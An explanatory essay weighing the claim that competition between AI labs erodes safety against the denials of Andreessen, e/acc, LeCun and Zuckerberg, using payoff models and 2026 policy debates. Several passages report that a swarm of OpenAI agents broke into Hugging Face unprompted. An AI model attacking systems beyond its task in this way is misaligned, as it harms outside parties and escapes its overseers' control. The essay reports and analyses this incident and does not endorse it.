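# The Case That Competition Does Not Make AI Less Safe: Andreessen, e/acc, LeCun and Meta

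## The argument that competition erodes AI safety, and the ways of denying it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, investors and staff. Many researchers, and several heads of AI companies, believe this competition makes AI less safe, because a developer that stops to test a model or fix its faults loses ground to one that does not. This is commonly called a race to the bottom, in which each developer skips safety work because rivals who skip it would gain, and all end up less safe. The dispute is mainly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. People may misuse these models, for example to attack computer networks or build biological weapons. The models may also do things that nobody wanted, which is a failure of alignment. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its users and developers intend, including when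 nobody is checking.

A smaller group denies that competition has this effect. Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI. Supporters of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began in 2022, want AI and markets to develop as fast as possible with little central control. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years. Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own AI models. They agree on the conclusion but on little of the reasoning, so a reply that refutes one of them may not refute the others. Breaking down the argument they reject helps show why.

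### Four premises

The corner-cutting argument needs all of the following.

1. Safety work costs time or performance. Testing delays a release, and safeguards can make a model slower or less useful.
2. Buyers do not repay that cost. They cannot easily tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one, or they care more about price and ability.
3. Falling behind is expensive. A lab that releases late loses customers, and with them the money for its next model.
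4. The harm from an unsafe system is grave, and it falls largely on outsiders.

Economists call the harm in the fourth premise an externality because it falls on people other than the buyer and the seller, so the price does not reflect it. Without that premise, the first three would describe an ordinary trade-off between quality and speed. Firms in every industry make such trade-offs, which mostly concern them and their customers.

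Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has given an example of the first and third premises from his own firm. He said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that Anthropic held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months, shortly before its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". The story reflects well on him, and no one can know what an earlier release would have earned, but it illustrates the kind of cost the argument is about.

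### Two labs

Suppose two labs sell competing models and earn 10 each. Safety testing costs 2. A lab that skips testing takes an amount *s* from a rival that tests, because its model reaches buyers sooner or does more. It also expects a private loss *h* from accidents, which includes lawsuits, repairs and damage to its reputation.

If the rival tests, a lab gets 8 by testing and 10 + *s* − *h* by skipping. If the rival skips, it gets 8 − *s* by testing and 10 − *h* by skipping. In both cases, the lab does better by skipping whenever *s* + 2 exceeds *h*, so its choice doesn't depend on what the rival does.

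With *s* = 5 and *h* = 4, a lab's earnings look like this:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab tests** | 8 | 3 |
| **Lab skips** | 11 | 6 |

Both labs skip testing and get 6 each, though they would get 8 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to the actual position of the AI companies in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Good intentions do not help much, because a lab that tests alone gets 3, the worst figure in the table.

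If *h* rises to 8, it exceeds *s* + 2, which is 7, so both labs test. Alternatively, buyers might prefer the tested product, so that a lab that skips testing loses 5 to its rival instead of gaining 5. Then *s* = −5, and both labs test even when *h* = 0 and accidents cost them nothing. Each lab gets 8, although each would get 10 if neither tested, so competition forces them to pay for testing that both would rather skip.

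A lab with no rival would test whenever *h* exceeds 2, the cost of testing. With a rival, the threshold becomes *s* + 2. If *s* = 5, competition changes the decision only when *h* is between 2 and 7, because below that range a monopolist would also skip testing, and above it rivals would test too. If *s* is negative, the threshold drops, and rivals test in some cases where a monopolist would not. In these terms, much of the dispute over whether competition harms safety is about whether *s* is positive or negative and how large *h* is.

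The fourth premise matters here because the labs' calculations leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose an untested model causes expected damage of 40 to the world at large. If the law and the market make its developer bear a tenth of that, *h* is 4 and both labs skip testing, leaving other people with losses of 36 from each model, far more than either lab earns. If the developer of the same model bears a fifth, *h* is 8 and both labs test.

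*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a fuller version of the argument. It models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and µ, and each team picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level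 of µ/(*en*), or total safety if that figure is 1 or more. With µ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%; with five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity is halved, they take full precautions. The main result is that more teams and more enmity usually raise the danger, and that the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. There is an exception when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Extra teams then lower the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. At *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the formula gives a chance of disaster of about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

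That model has a single prize and no customers or courts, so we can't use it to judge whether either would stop a race. But in the model every team, including the winner, loses everything in a disaster, and the teams still skimp on safety, which shows that externalities are not the only problem.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

For years this was mostly an argument among researchers, but in 2026 many employees of frontier AI companies publicly adopted it. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them had signed by July, described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. The signatories feared that AI was close to automating AI research, and they asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing the acceleration. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said in remarks that Axios reported,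 "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

In the same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and many in the industry took the incident as a warning. Hugging Face was neither the buyer nor the seller of the agents.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and he took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He warned that the dangers of AI grow when commercial incentives drive "a race to the bottom". He proposed three steps and committed Anthropic at once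 to the first, giving outside evaluators employee-like access to the company. He left the second, common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third to coordination with authoritarian governments. Coordinated pacing, he argued, would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Here he takes the third premise for granted, since a lab that slowed alone would presumably sacrifice that advantage.

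Support came within hours. Berkowitz (2026) collected the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. In these short posts, all three endorsed the remedy more plainly than the diagnosis.

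Amodei thinks competition can also do some good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes an opposing "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices. As his main illustration, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in it. In the two-lab example, this amounts to using the job market to make *s* smaller or even negative.

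A critic can also accept that competition erodes safety but distrust the people proposing remedies. The media scholar Dave Karpf answered Amodei's sentence about commercial incentives with "Yes, absolutely". But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, went on to argue that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that outside evaluators without the force of government behind them would be captured by the companies they watch. Karpf disagrees with Amodei about who should restrain the race, while Andreessen, LeCun, Zuckerberg and e/acc dispute the more basic claim that competition makes AI less safe.

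### What each denial rejects

Andreessen and LeCun reject the first half of the fourth premise. If no AI system is going to do grave harm, skipping some tests is an ordinary commercial decision. Andreessen wrote in a 2023 essay that AI is "not going to come alive any more than your toaster will", which Fudzilla quoted with some mockery in *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023). LeCun's reasons are more technical and concern what current language models lack. Both arguments depend on evidence about machines, so one could accept everything Amodei believes about markets and still agree with Andreessen and LeCun.

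Zuckerberg's denial is about markets. In a September 2026 post, three days after Amodei's essay, he argued that people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, so "labs have a strong natural incentive to make their ..." (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). This contradicts the second premise and makes *s* negative. ABC News's *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said AI companies face "significant liability" for harm. This implies that *h* is large, which goes against the second half of the fourth premise, since a lab that has to compensate outsiders no longer leaves them to bear the harm. The liability claim is also hard to reconcile with the toaster comparison, because courts can make *h* large only if unsafe AI does serious damage.

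The first premise also has an opponent, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and is not one of the four. The same day, Huang called the choice between speed and safe products "a false choice", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. But he also said that a company with an unsafe product should pause and fix it, which implies that safety sometimes takes time.

Meta and e/acc make a different argument, based on the balance of power, that AI is safest when many parties hold similar systems and can check one another. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg names "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and contrasts it with an extreme concentration of power. LeCun uses similar reasoning to support open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. Someone who holds this view can accept that each lab tests less than it would without rivals. They can still claim that a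 careless or hostile system does limited damage when many comparable systems exist, and that a world with only one or two such systems is dangerous however carefully their owners test. On this view, more competitors make AI safer, whereas in most cases of the Armstrong-Bostrom-Shulman model they add to the risk.

Andreessen also argues that the alternatives to competition are worse, which could be true even if all four premises were. One alternative is a cartel. He suspects that large companies spread fear of AI because they stand to profit from what critics call regulatory capture, in which established firms shape rules to keep rivals out. David Sacks, a technology investor who had served in the Trump administration, made the same charge in September 2026. According to Berkowitz, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would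 show the whole campaign to be a bid for regulatory capture. As Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, US antitrust law might also forbid an agreement among rivals to pause, whatever its purpose.

Andreessen also argued that delay does harm. "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote in a later manifesto, quoted by Fortune (2023). He raised competition with China too, ending his 2023 essay with a call for Western dominance in AI and the words "We win, they lose", as Guzman (2023) reported. Amodei partly accepts the point about China, writing that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over authoritarian states allows, because Chinese projects that had not slowed down would otherwise pull ahead.

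## Marc Andreessen and effective accelerationism

Andreessen made his case in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published that June on the website of his firm, a16z. He discusses five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. He dismisses the first four and accepts the fifth. Only the first and fifth have much to do with a race between labs.

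### The argument of the 2023 essay

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", meaning that it credits AI with a property that things of its kind cannot have. He argues that AI has no goals or desires because it is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and it has not been primed by billions of years of evolution to fight for survival, as animals have.

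The inference from AI not being alive to AI not having goals is doubtful. A chess program is not alive, yet it works towards checkmate and sacrifices pieces to get there. People who worry about alignment fear a far more capable system pursuing goals in this limited sense. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being asked to, which is some evidence against the claim that people control AI, but not evidence that an AI would set out to kill anyone. Andreessen also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", in a passage on censorship in the copy that a16z hosts. A system with that much control could do great damage just by malfunctioning.

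He also calls the fear unscientific, asking "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that the danger was close. This is a fair complaint about predictions of extinction, because nobody would survive to confirm them. It is weaker against narrower predictions, such as that agents will get round restrictions to finish a task, because an experiment can refute those. Andreessen also offers no test for his own forecast that "a world infused with AI will be much safer".

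Andreessen explains why so many people in the industry say they are afraid by borrowing an idea that economists took from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban out of conviction, and bootleggers made fortunes from it by selling illegal alcohol. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely expect a catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from startups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail", but according to Andreessen the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger. They may have grown for other reasons, though, and a larger bank is not necessarily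 a riskier one. The example would bear on safety only if the reform had made another crisis more likely, which he does not argue.

Andreessen concedes that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, "no question". But he thinks a ban is hopeless, because anyone can learn the mathematics and code, and stopping their spread would take a world government that watched every computer. He proposes instead that the authorities use existing laws to prevent or prosecute misuse, since hacking the Pentagon, stealing from a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes. He also proposes using AI for defence, because the same abilities that make it dangerous in the wrong hands make it useful for that purpose.

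Criminal law works best against people who expect to be caught and care if they are. It is less useful against an attack that kills thousands before the police charge anyone, or against harm that an AI system causes without anyone intending it. The second remedy depends on the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. Andreessen assumes the balance favours defenders, and his only evidence is that both sides can use the same tools.

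Andreessen comes closest to arguing that competition itself makes AI safer when he discusses inequality. He writes that sellers of AI will cut prices until everyone on the planet can afford it, "precisely because they are greedy" and want the largest possible market. This argument about price doesn't extend to safety, because buyers can see a price before they pay, but most of them cannot see how well a lab has tested its model. He also writes that startups will "continuously motivate big companies to be their best", but he doesn't say whether that includes safety.

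Andreessen thinks the gravest risk is that China will win "global AI dominance". He says its Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling the population and intends to spread that use abroad. His closing plan follows from this concern and includes no check on a model before its release. Large AI companies should build as fast and aggressively as they can, but without government protection from competitors. Startups should do the same, and the state should neither help nor hinder them. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with private companies to use AI for defence, and the West should aim for dominance "including ultimately inside China itself".

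That October, he warned in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would cause deaths. According to *The Accelerationists* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, he recommends accelerating technology as much as possible, and "then you deal with the issues as they arise". This has often been good advice, but it depends on the issues arising slowly enough, and on a small enough scale, for people to deal with them.

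### The doctrine of e/acc

Andreessen once called Based Beff Jezos, an anonymous account on X, a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Forbes revealed that the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and co-founded Extropic, an AI hardware company. Verdon also co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc). The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that has done much to spread concern about AI. According to Fortune (2023), e/acc's members believe the only ethical course is to pursue technological progress almost regardless of the consequences.

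Verdon's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* starts from physics. He argues that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to capture and use more energy, and that life, evolution and intelligence are all examples of this. He describes companies and states as larger organisms made up of people, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources towards whichever of these organisms are most useful to civilisation.

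From this he concludes that varied markets search for good ideas better than planners do. In a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu for the podcast Manifold, he described a free market as "many walkers in the landscape of ideas", who find technologies nobody was looking for. He said people who want to slow AI are trying to "kill variance" so that they can feel in control. According to the notes, planners fail because they see only part of a society, because information decays on its way up a hierarchy, and because their models are too simple for a chaotic system. Even total surveillance would not solve this last problem, since people would still need models they could understand.

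This is a serious argument against central planning of AI development. It is a weaker argument against a rule that labs must test a model before release, because nobody needs to forecast the whole economy to write or enforce that rule.

The physics adds little to the case. Verdon says that e/acc follows the "will of the universe". A reader replied below the notes with a story about a doctor who can treat a woman's cancer but declines, explaining that the universe wants the nutrients in her body to return to the ecosystem. If physics makes an outcome certain, it needs no movement to promote it, and if not, people need some other reason to want it.

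Verdon is more guarded than Andreessen about whether machines could have goals. He told Hsu that current models start up, do some work and shut down, and have little or no interest in their own survival. He allows that this could change, and that threats to unplug the machines might then provoke the conflict people fear. He also thinks dwelling on disasters makes them more likely. Researchers who study dangerous viruses may let one escape, and a lab that trains a model for cybersecurity may end up with a cyberweapon. The risk he describes is real for some research, but a lab that never looks for a dangerous ability can still build a model that has it, and will then find out later than it could have.

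### Natural selection as a guide to safety

The mathematics behind Verdon's case for variety is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In its simplest form, the theorem is that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to its variance in fitness.

To apply it to companies, suppose each type of firm has a share *p* of the market and a fixed growth rate *f*, which is its fitness. The average growth rate, weighted by share, is *m*. A type's share changes at the rate *p*(*f* − *m*), so it rises only if the type grows faster than average. The speed at which *m* rises is the sum of these changes in share, each multiplied by its type's *f*. Because the changes in share sum to zero, this total equals the weighted average of (*f* − *m*)², which is the variance in growth rates.

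Suppose half the market grows by 10% a year and the other half by 30%. The average is 20% and the variance is 0.1², or 0.01, so average growth rises by about one percentage point in the first year as the faster firms gain market share. If every firm grew by 20%, the average would stay at 20%. Selection reduces this variety, which is why Verdon wants society to keep producing more of it.

Fitness in this theorem means only growth. If some firms grow faster because they skip safety tests, then by the same arithmetic the practice will spread to nearly the whole market, which is the race to the bottom. Selection favours safe firms only where safety helps them grow, and harm to outsiders does not affect *f* unless someone makes the firm pay for it.

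Verdon also does not promise that fitness will track human welfare. In his notes, he professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence. He thinks life and intelligence will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and he prefers to measure progress by how much energy is captured. He expects humans who stay biological and unchanging to lose fitness and die out, while others change their genes or merge with machines. He hopes for a symbiosis in which neither people nor AIs live as parasites on the other, but his theory does not guarantee it, and AI development that harmed people could still count as progress by his measure.

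Selection also works only if other firms survive a failure. Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and over ten years it is about 63%. If the damage stays local, the other firms can learn from it, and the industry may end up safer than a monopoly, which has no rivals' mistakes to study. If a single disaster can end civilisation, no firm will be left to learn from it, and each extra firm makes such a disaster more likely.

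Verdon replies that central control also fails, and at a single point. Once the top of a hierarchy (its "root nodes") is corrupt, nothing outside it can correct the error. In the Hsu interview he said the greatest danger was "a huge gap in capabilities" between one company or country and the rest, because the stronger party could predict and dominate the weaker. For the same reason, he wants AI power to spread widely and supports open source.

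In the example, a sole controller would have to run a risk of nearly 10% a year to be as dangerous as the ten firms together. Someone who expects absolute power over AI to end in tyranny might well put the risk that high, and a tyranny equipped with AI might be as permanent as any other disaster. The reply is much weaker against limits that apply to every lab and leave them all in business. If each of the ten firms cut its risk to 0.1% a year, the total would fall to about 1% with all ten still operating.

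Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has similar worries but draws a different conclusion. He debated Verdon in 2026 on a podcast from a16z's cryptocurrency arm. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* summarises his alternative, d/acc, as more careful acceleration that avoids both concentrated power and loss of control. So the fear of concentrated power is not by itself an argument for going as fast as possible. a16z has nevertheless continued to oppose slowing down. Its *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), which reposted the debate in April, also lists an episode called "The Case Against an AI Pause".

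### China

Andreessen's point about China is a reason to race, but it does not show that racing is safe. It even strengthens part of the argument that competition leads developers to cut corners, because it makes falling behind look ruinous. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams take fewer precautions when there is more enmity between them, and Andreessen ranks a Chinese victory above every other risk from AI. He may be right that the West should accept more danger of accidents to prevent a Chinese victory, but that is a judgement about which risk to take.

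How much danger the West needs to accept depends on its lead over China. If American labs are a year ahead, they can spend some months testing a model and still be in front, but not if they are only a month ahead.

Supporters of speed can answer that leads don't last. Spies can steal a trained model, published methods cross borders, and a country short of chips can learn to make better ones. If AI is now speeding up AI research, a delay of a few months may also be a bigger setback than it once was. These are good reasons to guard a lead and use it sparingly, but poor reasons for haste in general, because a lab hurrying to beat a rival may neglect the security that keeps spies out.

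Much of the pressure on American labs also comes from one another. Andreessen could reply that this rivalry drives American progress, and he may be right. If so, the United States has a reason to keep several labs competing, but they could compete just as hard under shared rules on testing.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks repeatedly alleged regulatory capture in autumn 2026. In September, he dared the labs to slow down on their own and told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also opposed an approval process for new models.

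At the end of November, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that the requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about fixed costs is sound, since a $10 million audit would cost a company with $10 billion in sales 0.1% of its revenue and a startup with $10 million in sales all of it.

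This objection is partly about which models a law covers. In October Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic wrote. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Yet he conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A higher threshold would spare most startups the cost of complying and still cover the largest labs.

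Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable. Karpf, who wants regulation, points out that the company is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. However, VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, whereas a pure bootlegger would wait until the law held everyone back. The delay does not settle the matter, because six weeks is a short delay if it helps win years of protection from competitors.

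People's motives also don't show whether AI is dangerous, since a rule can enrich its sponsors and still prevent a disaster. Andreessen agrees, writing that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that bootleggers profit "even when the Baptists are right". He says that anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger, but the same test applies to him, because his firm makes money when AI companies grow. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay, remarked that Andreessen gets paid more the more AI succeeds, and that he never examines his own motives.

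Andreessen's firm has also worked hard to influence government policy. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", its name for startups. Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt found this hollow in June 2026, because Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a hostile survey of the firm's investments, says the firm helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a political fund that can spend without limit on US elections, and successfully pushed for an executive order meant to undermine state AI laws. This spending does not refute Andreessen's arguments, just as Anthropic's share sale does not refute Amodei's.

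Sacks's point about costs holds whatever anyone's motives are. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned of risks from smaller models too, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. Exempting small developers would protect startups from the cost of the rules but would not address those risks.

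## Yann LeCun and Meta: open models and the balance of power

LeCun and Zuckerberg believe that AI will be safer if developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. LeCun and Meta usually call this open source, although the developer may withhold the training data and code. LeCun mostly argues that the dangers are small and that control by a few firms is worse, while Zuckerberg relies more on an argument about the balance of power.

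### LeCun on risk

In an early 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterous" and said it wrongly assumes that an intelligent system wants to take control. He argued that humans have a drive to dominate because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, while orangutans, which are not social, have no such drive. He added that people set an AI system's goals, and that building in a wish to dominate would be stupid because nobody would buy the result. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he still isn't worried "at all" about extinction.

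Like Andreessen's point about evolution, this leaves out systems that do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. LeCun blames that attack on badly designed test environments.

LeCun also thinks language models lack too many abilities to be very dangerous, and he supports this with a calculation. A large model trains on about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at about 20 million bytes a second, has received roughly 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerve, or 50 times as much. LeCun concludes that most of what people know about the world never appears in text. But an attacker may not need a model with common sense. In a 2026 speech, LeCun acknowledged that language models can invent things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics, because a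 computer can check the answers. Breaking into computers is largely coding too, and an attacker soon finds out whether a break-in worked.

LeCun told TIME that engineers will build in guardrails as they make systems more powerful, in a long and arduous process. If someone builds a bad AI anyway, he said, "it's my good AI against your bad AI", and he compared this to societies having police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans already own very powerful weapons. Asked whether that was going well, he said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI, but this does not explain how the good AIs would win.

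LeCun has long held that governments should regulate products that use AI and leave research alone. He made a similar point at a Paris trade fair in June 2026, where TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." This rule works well for products like medical chatbots, where a regulator can find and fine the seller. It is harder to apply to open weights, because the lab that publishes them may call the release research, and a criminal who downloads them isn't selling a product.

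### Control of information, and Project Tapestry

In a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week in 2026, transcribed in Belshaw (2026), *On the importance of Open Source AI*, LeCun said that AI assistants will soon supply nearly all the information people receive. His greater fear is that a handful of American and Chinese companies will own them. Since every AI system is biased, in his view, he thinks such concentration would harm democracy, minority languages and political diversity. He argued that people need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. He called the security arguments for limiting access "very widely overstated" and compared such limits to restricting the printing press in the 15th century.

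His remedy is Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues at the AI Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes open-source AI. Countries, universities and companies would each digitise their own cultural material and use it to train a shared model, exchanging only parameters and not the data. In the usual form of this technique, called federated learning, each partner trains the same starting parameters on its own data, and a coordinator averages the results into the next shared version. Anyone could then adapt the finished model to a particular population. LeCun said a workshop in Paris in May drew participants from countries including India, Japan, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, and from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Intel.

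Tapestry's success would not show that racing is safe, because it is a collaboration whose members share their results and gain little by finishing first. The project as a whole would still compete with the big labs, since LeCun hopes it will outperform their models and says people "will just use the best system that's around". He also praises it for needing no heavy infrastructure or authorisations, which leaves open who would test the model before release. Thousands of assistants built on one base model may also share its faults, which is less of a problem with newspapers that have separate editors.

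LeCun's dispute with Amodei is about motives as well as risks. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that since GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", according to *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm. OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, first released only a reduced version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news. Researchers at Cornell later scored the credibility of the model's text out of ten, giving the full version 6.91 and a smaller one 6.72, according to *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. But a mistaken fear about a weak model in 2019 is little evidence about the dangers of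 much stronger models in 2026, or about Amodei's motives.

In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He has not asked for a ban on open models, and the statement described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. LeCun could answer that mandatory tests might amount to a ban in practice. If a regulator ignores any safeguard that users can remove, an open model with a dangerous ability will fail a test that a closed model with the same ability passes. Whether that is unfair depends on how much the closed model's safeguards protect people.

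### Zuckerberg's argument of 2024

In July 2024, when Meta released its largest Llama models, Zuckerberg published a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. His safety argument, as TIME reported it, covers unintentional harm, then deliberate misuse, then theft.

He argued that open models cause less unintentional harm because outsiders can examine and improve them, as they do with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can find and correct a mistake by reading the code, while a model's weights are billions of numbers and nobody can yet tell by reading them which ones will cause a bad answer. A contributor to The Hill argued that opening weights therefore carries more risk and brings smaller benefits than opening code.

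Access to a model's weights does help researchers, though. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that some research on alignment and on how models work internally requires the weights. Outsiders can also use them to check a developer's claims and to rehearse attacks with the tools that real attackers would use. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models. But while a company that hosts a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, an open model's developer has to hope that people install the new version. Users can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further on harmless data.

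On deliberate misuse, Zuckerberg wrote that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check "bad actors with less compute". Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, replied that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would use Llama to strengthen their hold on power. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, said attackers need to be lucky only once, while defenders need to be lucky every time.

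More computing power helps only with the parts of defence that computers do. Suppose attackers and defenders get the same model on the same day, and the attackers need ten days to find and exploit a flaw in a widely used program. The defenders have ten times the computing power and find the flaw in one day, but they need another 30 days to install the fix on every machine. The attackers can strike from day 10, and the last machines stay exposed until day 31, a window of 21 days. With a hundred times the computing power, the defenders would find the flaw in under three hours, but the window would shrink by less than a day. Giving the defenders the model three weeks before the attackers would close the window.

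In biology the window could be much longer. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He doesn't claim to know this, and wants models tested before release to find out. Zuckerberg's argument, like Andreessen's case for defensive AI, depends on the balance between offence and defence, which may differ from one kind of attack to another.

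Zuckerberg's last point was that closing models would not keep them from China, because China is good at espionage and most technology companies cannot protect their weights from it. He argued that closed models would therefore leave a few big companies and America's adversaries with the best AI, and startups and universities without it. Miotti replied that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". A spy agency that steals a model also has reasons to keep it secret, whereas anyone can download a published one, including criminals who could never have stolen it. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore much stronger against trying to keep models from China than against trying to keep them from small groups.

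### What the 2026 essay adds

*The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, extends the argument from misuse to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. Because people disagree about what is good, he thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, so he wants to give each person their own. Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligence could break into almost anything, he says, while universal access would lead to stronger systems everywhere.

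The lawyer example works because courts have rules and a judge, each side gets to answer the other, and a higher court can correct a mistake. An attack on a power grid has none of these features, and an engineered virus can kill people before anyone responds. Even in court, the lawyers might not be equal, because Zuckerberg plans to auction extra computing power and a rich litigant could pay for their AI lawyer to run for longer.

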